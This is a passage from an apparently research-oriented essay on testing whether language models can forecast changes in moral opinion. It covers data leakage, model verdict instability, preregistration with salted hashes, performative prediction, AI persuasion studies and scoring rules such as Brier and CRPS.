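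Telling the model to ignore what it learned later doesn't solve the problem. Ghenis's example prompt describes the model as "a social scientist in 2021". According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), such instructions fail because language models can't reliably date their own knowledge. *TEMPO* reports that training models to use only information available at a given date cut leakage from between 2 and 13 percent to between 0.6 and 3.7 percent. The tasks were ranking stocks, estimating salaries and predicting legal outcomes, so we don't know how well the training would work for moral opinion.

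Outcomes can also leak through the choice of questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Someone who later writes test questions from news reports will write few about that company, because the news has stopped covering it, although forecasters could have asked many before it closed. Similarly, a researcher who picks survey questions in 2026 to test forecasts from 2010 may favour issues that became famous because opinion on them changed.

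The safest solution is to use outcomes that didn't exist when the developer released the model. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a German election survey from early 2025 and an American health survey from late 2024. For one of its two models, the developer documented no training cutoff. The German data had come out a month before that model did, so only the American data were guaranteed to be absent from its training data.

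Another option is to use a model trained only on old text. Yakura and colleagues had a model trained on English text published before 1930 give verdicts on 12 moral questions, which they chose from about 420 that Gallup and the General Social Survey had asked. They used the verdicts in an experiment with people and did not test the model as a forecaster. But a researcher could ask it to predict how Americans would answer the same questions in 1950 or 1970. A good score could not come from memorized poll results, but a poor one would be hard to interpret because the model is small and its training text overrepresents people who got published.

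### The 2024 test

Ghenis also ran a cleaner test, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted the results of the 2024 General Social Survey. The model's training data ended in October 2023, so it can't have seen the results. According to NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025), interviewing ran from April to December 2024, and the data came out in June 2025.

GPT-4o received the share of Americans who say that sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are "not wrong at all", which rose from 11 percent in 1973 to 62 percent in 2021. It forecast 69 percent for 2024, with a 90 percent interval from 66 to 72. The actual share was 54.7 percent, so the forecast missed by 14 points. The persistence baseline, which assumes no change from 2021, would have missed by 7. On marijuana, the model forecast 73 percent and the result was 68.5 percent, again outside its interval.

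*Simulating Values*, a chapter in Ghenis's online book *Society in Silico*, reports that GPT-4o's average error across 17 questions was 4.8 points, compared with 7.2 for a straight-line extrapolation and 10.6 for the historical mean. The chapter's claim that the model beat baselines by a factor of 2.2 rests on the historical mean, which is easy to beat when opinion has been rising for decades. The comparison leaves out the persistence baseline, a forecast of no change. That forecast would have missed by an average of 3.3 points on the six questions for which the preprint gives both 2021 and 2024 figures. Opinion on the other eleven may have moved more, but the model probably had little or no advantage over the persistence baseline.

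GPT-4o was also overconfident. Its 80 percent intervals contained the actual outcome for 59 percent of the questions. Ghenis calculated from the same 2024 results that the intervals needed to be 21 percent wider, so the better coverage after this correction is not independent evidence that it works.

This test was free of leakage, but Ghenis says that he did not preregister it and that he came up with his explanation for the 2024 reversal after discovering it. He could therefore have tried several prompts and kept the one that worked best, though the headline forecast failed, which suggests that he didn't.

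### Whether the reversal was real

Ghenis's preprint puts acceptance at 62 percent in 2021, while the book chapter has it dropping "from 72% to 55%" after 2022. The counts in the General Social Survey's *homosex* table support the preprint's figure. In 2021, 1,621 of the 2,611 people who chose one of the four answers said "not wrong at all", which is 62 percent. In 2022, 1,377 of 2,249 did, or 61 percent. Demo Memo's *not wrong at all 61* (2022), a blog post on the survey, gives 61 percent for 2021. The fall was therefore about 7 points, not 17, though the table stops at 2022 and the 2024 figure of 54.7 percent rests on Ghenis's own calculation from that year's data.

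Gallup asks a similar question every May, whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable. Gallup (2025) gives the yearly figures, and Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) adds the latest:

| Year | "Not wrong at all" (General Social Survey) | "Morally acceptable" (Gallup) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 57% | 67% |
| 2021 | 62% | 69% |
| 2022 | 61% | 71% |
| 2023 | – | 64% |
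| 2024 | 55% | 64% |
| 2025 | – | 64% |
| 2026 | – | 62% |

The reversal is very probably real. The two surveys use different wording and methods, and both show a fall of about 7 points from the peak. Ghenis suggests that some of the change may come from the General Social Survey's move to web interviews. That can't explain much of the fall after 2022, because NORC used the same mixture of web and face-to-face interviews in 2022 and 2024. NORC did introduce new weights in 2024, which could shift a weighted percentage slightly. If as many people answered in 2024 as in 2022, the margin of error on the change is about three points, or somewhat more because the survey isn't a simple random sample.

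It is less clear whose opinions changed. In Gallup's data, the share of Republicans who find same-sex relations morally acceptable has fallen 21 points since 2022, to 35 percent, while Democrats have hardly moved. Ghenis's breakdown of the General Social Survey shows falls in all parties and all age groups, including a drop from 79 to 69 percent among people under 30, which generational replacement can't explain. Gallup notes that the change came as conservative leaders pushed back against diversity programmes. This fits Kiley and Vaisey's finding that opinion on gay rights had moved when leading politicians changed their positions.

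The choice of question would also have affected a forecaster's score. Support for legal same-sex marriage stayed between 68 and 71 percent from 2021 to 2025, as Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* reports, while moral acceptance of same-sex relations fell 7 points in a single year. A model that forecast no change would have scored much better on the marriage question than on the moral one.

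GPT-4o's error is partly excusable because the example prompt gives figures only up to 2021. However, the 2022 result and Gallup's fall to 64 percent were both public before the model's training data ended. A forecaster with all the polls published by October 2023 would have had good reason to doubt that the rise would continue, but nobody has tested whether GPT-4o would have used those polls.

### Forecasts to 2100

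Ghenis argues that the fall is short-term noise around a robust 48-year trend, and uses GPT-4o to forecast opinion much further ahead. The model predicts that acceptance of same-sex relations will reach 66 percent in 2030 (80 percent interval 57 to 75), 75 percent in 2050 and 80 percent in 2100. The book chapter forecasts 62 percent for 2030, with a wider interval of 49 to 75, and the same 80 percent for 2100. Support for legal abortion is forecast to stay at 60 percent throughout, and trust in other people to stay below 30 percent.

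The intervals seem unreliable. The one for marijuana in 2050 runs from 57 to an impossible 103 percent. For same-sex relations, the interval for 2100 is no wider than the one for 2050, although forecasts further ahead should be less certain. The 2024 result is already below the interval for 2030, though a rise of only two or three points would bring it back inside.

It is also hard to treat the fall as noise because acceptance in Gallup's series has stayed at least 7 points below its peak for four years. The argument could be right about 2100, but no earlier survey can show that it is wrong, because a defender can call any setback temporary. The forecasts for 2030 are more useful for judging the model because surveys that year can show them to be wrong.

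ProgressGym, the benchmark described earlier that simulates people from nine successive centuries, was a more ambitious attempt to look ahead. Qiu and colleagues summarised each century's values as scores on 19 dimensions and compared two ways of preparing an AI system for later centuries. One kept training it on the current century's preferences, and the other trained it on preferences extrapolated from past changes. With one standard training method, using current preferences scored 31.7 on the future-prediction task, and extrapolation scored between 29.8 and 31.3. With another, the more complex form of extrapolation did better, scoring 29.5 against 23.3 for current preferences. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and say that their simulated people had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. The benchmark is an early statement of the problem and offers little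 evidence about how well anyone can solve it.

### Tests of 2026 models

The models in Ghenis's tests are old by the standards of October 2026. The best evidence on newer models comes from *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026), which compared four of them (Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) with World Values Survey results from 40 countries over more than twenty years. The models estimated how people in a given country and year would have answered ten of the survey's questions. The researchers used the answers to place each country on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. They then compared each country's actual path on the map with the path based on the model's estimates.

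The models did well on recent opinion and less well on change. When the question about a country gave no year, they placed the country on average 0.15 to 0.24 units from its latest surveyed position, on a map where the average country lies 0.40 units from the centre. But the answers often resembled surveys older than the latest one, by an average of 4.5 years for Gemini and 7 for Claude. Adding the latest survey year to the question made almost no difference.

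Opinion in ten countries had moved steadily in one direction. For a typical one of these, Claude reproduced 45 percent of the movement and Qwen, the best on this measure, reproduced 68 percent. Ghenis's older model had predicted changes about 44 percent as large as the real ones, so newer language models may still understate change as older ones did. The four models also predicted change in countries where opinion had hardly moved.

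The models had the most trouble reproducing reversals. Six countries, including India, Japan and Indonesia, had moved one way and then turned back. That gave the four models 24 chances to reproduce a reversal, and they succeeded four times. They were also weak on timing. When Daryani and colleagues shuffled each model's movements between periods, the match with the real path got consistently worse only for Gemini. This suggests that the other models had mainly learned the general drift towards secular and self-expression values.

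The surveys were over and the models had probably read about many of the changes, so this was not a forecasting test. A model that can't reproduce a reversal described in its training data is unlikely to predict a future one. But these models were not given past survey figures, and a model with the survey history in its prompt, as in Ghenis's tests, might do better.

*Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) takes that approach further. The researchers trained models on successive waves of the survey in China and the United States, gave them descriptions of intervening events, and had them predict the answers in the latest wave. But at least one of the base models, Qwen3, came out after that wave ended, so the test has the same leakage problem.

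A researcher might try to correct for understated change by doubling the change a model predicts. This would have helped on most questions in Ghenis's 2010 test, but in 2024 it would have raised GPT-4o's forecast from 69 to 76 percent and its error from 14 to 21 points.

### What people would think after reflection

Ghenis's larger aim is to forecast what people would value after long reflection in a world without scarcity. As an indirect clue, he notes that 43 percent of Americans in the lowest income quarter accepted same-sex relations in 2024, compared with 67 percent in the highest, and he suggests that growing wealth could shift everyone's values in the same direction. He grants that education or city life could explain the gap. Even if income were the cause, the comparison would show only what richer people think now, and they may have reflected no more than anyone else.

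An early project came closer to studying reflection itself. In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to predict people's slow judgments from their quick ones. Slow judgments are expensive to collect, so the researchers hoped an algorithm could learn from many quick answers and a few slow ones. Ought, a research organisation involved in the project, described the goal as building systems that "predict human preferences after deliberation".

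More than 800 people made about 25,000 judgments. Some were about quantities, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and others were about whether a politician's statement was true. Participants gave the probability that a claim was true after 15 or 30 seconds, then had two more periods to revise it. For the political statements, they could search the web.

The dataset turned out to be a poor test of the algorithms. Slow judgments were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than the researchers had expected. Differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise, so the algorithms couldn't use one person's answers to predict those of similar people. The questions also had factual answers, and people had at most six minutes to think. Evans and colleagues published the failure in detail so that others could avoid it. The same noise would make it hard to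 forecast which individuals will come to endorse the verdict on meat.

The 2026 study by Jang and colleagues includes the closest test of modern models. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. Among participants who took a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0 percent at first, 59.3 percent after they had studied the arguments, and 59.2 percent after a three-day session. Jang and colleagues had six models simulate 498 real respondents, based on each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated participants answered the survey, read summaries of both sides and debated in groups of six.

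Before the debate, the models' simulated share in favour of resuming ranged from 29 to 89 percent. Afterwards it was between 31 and 49 percent, so every model wrongly predicted a majority against resuming. A forecast of no change from the first survey would have missed the final result by about two points, while the simulations missed it by 10 to 29 points.

Jang and colleagues also ran a control in which each simulated participant saw only its own earlier statements. The final shares were at most 9 points away from those of the debates, so much of the apparent change of mind did not come from other participants' arguments. The simulated participants were also far more likely to switch sides when a counter-argument was labelled as their own earlier statement than when it was attributed to another participant.

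Leakage didn't make the simulations accurate. When asked directly, all six models correctly stated that the real panel had recommended resuming construction, yet the participants they played still turned against it. The real discussion was much richer than the simulated one, with expert presentations and moderators, and the models knew only five facts about each person. This was also a single poll, in which opinion barely changed. *DeliberationBench* (2026) notes that deliberative polls quite often produce substantial net changes, and the persistence baseline would do worse on those.

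Nobody seems to have run the simpler experiment of describing a deliberative poll's participants, briefing materials and initial result to a model and asking what percentage will agree afterwards. A researcher could do this before the next such poll, with no risk of leakage, and have an answer within days.

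## Choosing the verdicts and locking the forecasts

Any forecaster, whether a language model, a formula or a panel of psychologists, can look skilled on easy questions. Suppose the researcher collects 100 moral verdicts from an AI system, and 90 of them resemble "It is wrong to torture a dog for fun." Nearly everyone agrees with those 90 now and will still agree in 2029. A forecaster who gives each of them a 100 percent chance of majority support gets a perfect Brier score of 0. If the same forecaster can only guess on the other ten and says 50 percent for each, those score 0.25 whatever happens, and the average over all 100 is 0.025. A forecaster with real insight, who scores 0.10 on the ten hard verdicts, averages 0.010. Both averages look nearly perfect, and the gap between the two forecasters shrinks from 0.15 on the hard verdicts to 0.015 overall.

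A similar effect appears when AI systems are compared with each other. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, had five models judge 100 moral scenarios. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored 0.78. All five agreed on 79 of the scenarios, and on the remaining 21 the score was 0.08. Part of that drop is inevitable because Madur selected the 21 for disagreement, but it shows how much easy cases can raise an average.

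Contested verdicts also matter because the test is meant to show whether the AI system noticed something people had missed. Only a verdict that most people reject at first can provide evidence of this. If 95 percent of people already accept a verdict, their agreement in 2029 is no evidence that the system noticed something they had missed.

Choosing unpopular verdicts isn't enough, however, because a verdict with 3 percent support is as predictable as one with 95 percent. Moral opinion usually moves slowly, so in a two-year test hardly any verdict will cross 50 percent unless it starts just below. A forecaster can say "no majority" for the unpopular verdicts and be right about nearly all of them, whether or not they are slowly gaining support. The researcher should therefore include verdicts with different levels of support and rely mainly on the forecast percentages.

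### Drawing the set by a rule

If the researcher picks the verdicts by hand, readers will suspect that she chose ones on which she expected the AI system to do well. They may be right even if she didn't mean to. She chose the meat verdict because it came to mind, so it should enter the real test only if a rule selects it. One possible rule has five steps:

1. Start from questions that other people wrote, such as the roughly 420 moral questions from Gallup and the General Social Survey that Yakura and colleagues drew on. Add new questions from people with no stake in the result, because old surveys miss recent issues and language models have read a lot about the old ones.
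2. Ask the AI system for a verdict on every question, in sessions that don't mention forecasting. Drop the questions on which it keeps changing its answer.
3. Put the remaining verdicts to a sample of people and keep those that fewer than half accept. Confirm this with a second sample.
4. Sort the contested verdicts by topic and by level of support, then draw the same number at random from each group. Otherwise ten versions of the abortion question could decide the result.
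5. Draw some comparison claims in the same way. These are unpopular moral claims that the AI system rejects too.

A researcher could also repeat the random draw until she liked the result. To prevent this, she can publish the sorted list first and announce that the winning numbers of a particular lottery on a later date will decide which verdicts enter the test.

The comparison claims help prevent a misreading of the results. Suppose average support for the AI system's contested verdicts rises by three points. If support for the unpopular claims it rejects rises by the same amount, the cause is probably something that affects all unpopular claims, such as a change in who answers surveys, rather than anything specific to the AI system's verdicts.

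The researcher should also publish how many questions she lost at each step. If she starts with 400 and ends with 40, the size of the test in the next section, readers need to know how many of the other 360 were popular, how many were unstable and how many were not drawn.

### How model verdicts shift

Nobody can test whether people will come to accept an AI system's verdict if the system would have given the opposite one had someone asked differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They took 2,939 disputes from r/AmItheAsshole, an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was at fault. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, sorted each dispute into one of five verdicts, such as "self at fault" or "no one at fault". The researchers then changed either the text of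 the dispute or the way they asked:

| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| None, asked again | 8.3% |
| One sentence or trivial detail altered | 7.5% |
| Story retold in a neutral first person or in the third person | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instruction to judge, only the story | 55.0% |

Small edits changed the verdicts no more than asking again did. Retelling the same facts from another point of view made a large difference, and so did moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the conversation. Moving the instructions flipped 39 percent of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11 percent of Claude's.

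When the models received only the story, they blamed the narrator in 9 percent of cases, compared with 38 percent when they had to give a verdict first. They tended to offer sympathy and practical advice, and gave no verdict in about a fifth of cases. The 55 percent figure is the least certain in the table because another model sorted these free-form answers into the five categories. Two people who sorted a sample of the answers agreed only 66 percent of the time.

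This matters for the meat verdict because an AI system might say that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong when a researcher asks for a judgment, yet offer recipes and reassurance to a user who describes her weekly shopping. The researcher has to say which response she is testing, and the judgment is the natural choice because it states a claim that people can accept or reject.

Newer models seem steadier, at least on yes-or-no questions. In Madur's experiment, switching on a model's reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem before answering, changed between 1 percent of verdicts (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) and 9 percent (Qwen3.5). When Madur worded the same scenario in two ways, each model gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs. But Madur wrote the scenarios alone and collected only three answers to each. The reasoning modes were also hard to compare, because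 Claude used an average of 33 tokens of reasoning, about two sentences, while Qwen3.5 used 2,639. Claude's verdicts may have been stable only because it barely reasoned.

Reasoning doesn't make verdicts stable either. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models and found that 19.4 percent of their verdicts flipped when the prompt format changed.

Some changes to a question should change the verdict. Most people would judge someone who smuggles medicine for her own child less harshly than someone who does it for a stranger. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added such details to dilemmas in which a person could help others by breaking a moral rule. Across 22 models, the added context usually made rule-breaking 5 to 15 percentage points more likely. A survey of 132 people found shifts of similar size. On average, the models responded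 most to an explicit statement of the benefits, while people responded most when the person in need was someone close.

The wording of a verdict should therefore include its context, as the meat verdict does with its clause about alternatives. If the AI system would also excuse a parent on a tight budget, the verdict should include that exception.

### A threshold for a stable verdict

Sauter and Schirmer's sampling method is a good basis for deciding what counts as a system's verdict. They asked each model about each dilemma 60 times, using three wordings, two orders for the answer options and ten repetitions, with every dilemma in a separate session. The researcher can do the same, with reasoning switched on for half of the repetitions. She accepts an answer as the system's verdict only if at least 54 of the 60 responses give it.

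If the responses are independent, a system that gives an answer 95 percent of the time will pass this threshold about 97 percent of the time, and a system that gives it 80 percent of the time will pass about 3 percent of the time. The six permitted exceptions are also too few to form a majority under any one wording, so a verdict can't pass if it depends on a particular wording.

The verdicts this threshold removes are likely to be about difficult questions, so a test limited to stable verdicts leaves out many of the cases in which an AI system's moral judgment is most in doubt. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, verdicts of "no one at fault" flipped 54 percent of the time when the text changed, compared with 9 percent for verdicts that blamed the other person. The researcher can score verdicts with 42 to 53 matching responses as a separate group and leave them out of the main result.

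### What goes into the record

The researcher locks the forecasts after the first survey, because forecasters need its results, and before participants begin the reflection procedure. For a two-year wait, this means within days of the first survey. The record contains:

1. **The model.** The exact version, the date, the reasoning setting and every raw response. Names and settings change quickly. By the time Madur published the results of the April 2026 experiment, Anthropic was already recommending a different reasoning setting from the one Madur had used with Claude. A model with downloadable weights is preferable because anyone can run it again in 2029.
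2. **The prompts.** The full text, including which instructions were in the system prompt, and any survey history or news that the model received.
3. **The verdicts.** Their final wording, the rule for drawing them and the comparison claims.
4. **The forecasts.** A percentage and a probability of a majority from every forecaster for every verdict. A model's forecasts vary between runs as its verdicts do, so the researcher asks 20 times and locks the median. She also writes out the baselines as numbers.
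5. **The exclusion rules.** Which participants count, how to weight the ones who come back, and what would cancel a question, such as a law that changes its meaning.
6. **The scoring rule.** One main score and one main comparison, preferably as a working script that someone can run on the outcome data without making further choices.
7. **The settlement date.** When the second survey takes place, who runs it and what happens if it is late, as the General Social Survey was during the pandemic. Ideally, the people who run the second survey have no forecast in the test.

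She then files the record with a registry such as OSF, so that readers can tell which results she had committed to in advance. Two recent projects on how AI changes people's minds did this. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, registered the last two of their three experiments. In the last one, absurd reasons for a piece of advice pushed people in the opposite direction. They had not registered this as a prediction, and they advise readers to interpret it cautiously. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, registered four experiments, list their departures from the plans in an appendix, and state that they did not register a follow-up survey in September 2026.

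In the follow-up, 2,782 of the 4,055 people from the first three experiments, or about 69 percent, answered again 5 to 10 months later. The return rate will probably be lower over two years, so the meat test could well be canceled under the rule that requires at least 600 of 1,000 people to return.

### Hiding a forecast with a salted hash

Participants might read a public record of the forecasts. To keep the forecasts secret and still be able to prove later that she didn't change them, the researcher uses a *hash function*, a standard procedure that turns any file into a short code. A common one, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can construct another file with the same code or work out the file from its code.

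The researcher publishes the SHA-256 code of her forecast file in 2027 and keeps the forecasts private. In 2029 she releases the file, and anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches the published one.

A short file is easy to guess, however. If it contains only a whole-number percentage for the meat verdict, a reader could compute the code for all 101 possibilities and find the one that matches. To prevent this, the researcher adds a *salt*, a long string of random characters, before she computes the code. The reader would then have to guess the salt too, which is practically impossible. She releases the salt with the forecasts.

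A salted hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the code was published, but it doesn't show that the file was the only one. A dishonest forecaster could publish ten codes for ten different sets of forecasts and reveal only the best. The registered record should therefore list every code that counts and state that any forecast left unrevealed gets the worst possible score. Someone outside the project should also keep a copy of the file and the salt, because without both, nobody can check the forecasts against the code.

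The researcher needs secrecy only for forecasts that could change the result. The model version, the exclusion rules and the scoring rule can be public from the start, so critics can find mistakes while she can still correct them. The forecasts and the list of verdicts should stay hidden from participants until the last survey. Forecasters shouldn't see each other's numbers before they lock their own, because a panel of experts might otherwise copy the AI system. A private registration is enough for guided reflection that lasts a few days. Strimling and colleagues published their forecasts up to 2030 openly, which seems harmless because few of the Americans who answer the General Social Survey will read them.

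### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast can influence its outcome even if nobody cheats. Researchers call this *performative prediction*, and Perdomo and colleagues introduced a framework for it in 2020. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), this influence can make a forecast inaccurate or self-fulfilling.

Suppose that 32 percent of participants would agree with the meat verdict in 2029 if they never saw a forecast. Suppose also that people drift towards what they hear others will think, so that a published forecast of *p* percent adds half the gap between *p* and today's 30 percent:

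outcome = 32 + 0.5 × (*p* − 30)

A published forecast of 34 percent leads to an outcome of 34 percent and appears exactly right, although publishing it caused half of the four-point rise. A published forecast of 36 percent leads to an outcome of 35 percent and misses by one point, but it would have missed by four if it had been kept secret.

People might also resent the forecast and move away from it. With −0.5 in place of 0.5, a forecast of 36 percent leads to an outcome of 29 percent. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such self-negating effects make accurate public forecasts of the economy generally impossible. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence the outcome and still come true. In the resentful version of the meat example, a published forecast of about 31.3 percent would come true.

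Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that an algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently, but that they can pass every test of calibration while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. In the extreme case where people adopt each verdict with exactly the probability that the AI system announces, every possible forecast is perfectly calibrated, including an uninformative "50 percent" for every verdict. The system could also get a perfect Brier score by always announcing 0 or 100 percent, because its announcement would decide the outcome. As Perdomo points out, someone who saw only the forecasts and the outcomes might conclude that the system was just a great predictor.

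The locked record therefore can't show whether the forecaster influenced the result. To detect that influence, the researcher has to build comparisons into the test, and the comparisons depend on how the influence reaches participants.

### Participants who see the forecast

Participants might see a forecast in the news or in a careless survey. Landes and colleagues found that people don't need reasons to follow an AI system's moral opinion on everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer who will pay $300. In the third experiment, 663 British adults judged a dilemma like this, and then a chatbot advised them to choose the selfish option. Some were given good reasons, some none, and some nonsense, such as a prediction by fortune-telling squirrels.

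On a 100-point scale, advice without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and adding good reasons did not increase the effect. Absurd reasons moved them about 7 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation if it seems good enough, without weighing the argument. In the second experiment, some participants first got useless answers from the same chatbot, including a suggestion to handle lazy teammates with interpretive dance. They rated the chatbot as much worse, but its later advice moved them as much as the other participants.

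A forecast of what other people will think is probably a weaker signal than direct advice, so these figures may overstate the risk. They also describe immediate effects on small dilemmas, and Landes and colleagues suspect that the effects fade. But most participants in the third experiment said the chatbot had not affected their answer, so the researcher can't detect this kind of influence by asking participants about it.

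If a forecast influences people's judgments, those who saw it should end up closer to it than those who did not. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the release of a prediction as an intervention, like giving a drug, which suggests testing for this influence with a randomized experiment. The researcher shows the forecast to a random half of a separate sample and compares the halves, because other differences could explain a gap between volunteers who happened to read it and those who didn't. For the main group, the researcher keeps the forecasts secret by publishing only a salted hash of them.

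### Arguments from the forecasting system

The problem is worse if the AI system that makes the forecasts also writes the material for guided reflection, because it is then partly forecasting its own ability to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasive AI systems can be. British participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations typically took 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, AI systems moved people's ratings by about 14 points and elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by about 8, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

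Among people who began by opposing the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to groups of human persuaders. If the AI system in the meat example converted 48 percent of the 700 people who don't agree with its verdict, and nobody moved the other way, agreement would rise from 30 to about 64 percent, and any forecast of a majority would immediately come true.

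We would learn little about the verdict from such a success. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. AI systems made about 37 claims per conversation, but when the experimenters limited them to the speed and length of human messages, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than the debaters. These conversations were about policy positions, and moral convictions may be harder to change. But Landes and colleagues found that the same model could push moral judgments either way. In their second experiment, people moved about 18 points towards the selfish option after advice in favor of it, and about 6 points towards the generous option after the opposite advice.

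Most of the persuasion had also faded among the people who answered again after 5 to 10 months. The effect of AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

These results suggest two signs that the system is influencing people's views. Its forecasts come true among people who read its arguments but not among people who read someone else's, and agreement falls back when the researcher asks again months later. The researcher can avoid this by having other people write balanced material. To test AI-written arguments, she can have the system argue for its verdict with one random group and against it, equally hard, with another. If it moves both groups equally far toward the side it argued, the result reflects its skill at persuasion.

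### AI systems everywhere during the wait

During a two-year wait, participants will also talk to AI systems outside the test. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and that some of these conversations can shift political views. The systems also tend to give the same moral answers (the agreement score in Madur's experiment was 0.78), so a participant who asks any leading assistant about factory farming may hear something close to the verdict under test. If she comes to accept it, the forecast will look right even though AI systems helped cause the change it predicted.

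The size of this effect is unknown. A single conversation still had an effect of 1.9 points months later. That is not negligible compared with the total rise of four points in the meat example, though the first figure comes from a rating scale and the second is a percentage of people. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Assistants could also keep opinion from changing, as in the simulation by Tomašev and colleagues.

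The researcher can look for signs that AI systems are shifting opinion. She can ask participants in 2027 how often they use chatbots and check whether heavy users move further towards the AI system's verdicts than light users. But heavy users may be younger or more open to new ideas, which would produce the same pattern. A better test is to record the answers of several leading systems at the start and every six months after that. If opinion moves more towards verdicts that all the systems share than towards those on which they disagree, AI systems may be responsible. Even this is weak evidence, because the systems may agree on the verdicts with the best arguments behind them.

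The researcher cannot correct for this kind of influence, because every available comparison group has lived with the same assistants, including the fresh sample she recruits in 2029. She could ask some participants to avoid AI systems for two years, but few would manage it, and those who did would be unusual people. In the two-year test, she can therefore measure how far participants moved towards the AI system's verdicts, but not how far they would have moved without AI systems around them. Guided reflection over a few days leaves much less time for outside influence.

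## Scoring the forecasts

After the second survey, the researcher can compare the result for every verdict with the locked forecasts. Forecasts of the probability that a majority will endorse a verdict need a different score from forecasts of the percentage of people who will endorse it.

### Scores for probabilities

With *p* for the forecast probability and *o* for the outcome, coded 1 or 0, the formula is

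Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25, and one who is always certain and wrong scores 1. Older papers may use a different scale. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to report something other than what they expected. A small sum shows that this one doesn't. Suppose the AI system's best estimate is a 20 percent chance that a majority will accept the meat verdict. If it reports 0.2, its expected score is

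0.2 × (0.2 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.2 − 0)² = 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.16

If a forecaster whose real estimate is 0.2 reports 0 to look decisive, its expected Brier score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.20. Reporting 0.4 gives the same expected score. In general, when the forecaster's real estimate is *q* and the reported probability is *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if *p* equals *q*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score *strictly proper* if only an honest forecast gets the best expected score.

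Some natural alternatives lack this property. With the plain gap instead of the squared gap, the expected score in the example is 0.2(1 − *p*) + 0.8*p*, or 0.2 + 0.6*p*, which is lowest at *p* = 0. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds show in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that under this score a forecaster should answer 0 or 1 unless the chance is exactly one half. Counting the percentage of correct directions treats forecasts of 1 percent and 49 percent alike, as "no majority", so a forecaster gains nothing by distinguishing them.

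The *logarithmic score* is also strictly proper. It is −ln(*r*), where *r* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The penalty is 0.22 for giving the actual outcome a probability of 0.8, 0.69 for 0.5, 3.0 for 0.05, and infinite for 0. If one forecaster gives a majority a 1 percent chance of forming, another gives it 0.1 percent, and it forms, their Brier scores are nearly the same (0.980 and 0.998), but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The logarithmic score therefore suits a researcher who cares a lot about overconfidence. But a single confident mistake can outweigh dozens of good forecasts, so the Brier score is a safer main score for a test with few verdicts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends reporting both, together with calibration.

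For the Brier and logarithmic scores as defined here, lower is better. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), statisticians use both conventions, and Gneiting and Raftery write their scores so that higher is better. Readers should therefore check which convention applies to a score.

### Scores for forecast percentages

For percentages the simplest score is the squared error. On the meat verdict, the AI system missed by 2 points and the persistence baseline by 4, so their squared errors are 4 and 16. The skill score compares the two:

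skill = 1 − (forecaster's average error ÷ baseline's average error)

With squared errors, the score here is 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. With absolute errors, the same forecast would score 1 − 2/4 = 0.5, so the locked record has to specify which error measure is used.

A single percentage also leaves out how sure the forecaster was. The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, uses the forecaster's whole probability distribution. For every possible percentage *y*, one asks "Will the result be *y* or lower?" and takes the Brier score of the forecaster's answer. The CRPS adds up these scores over all values of *y*:

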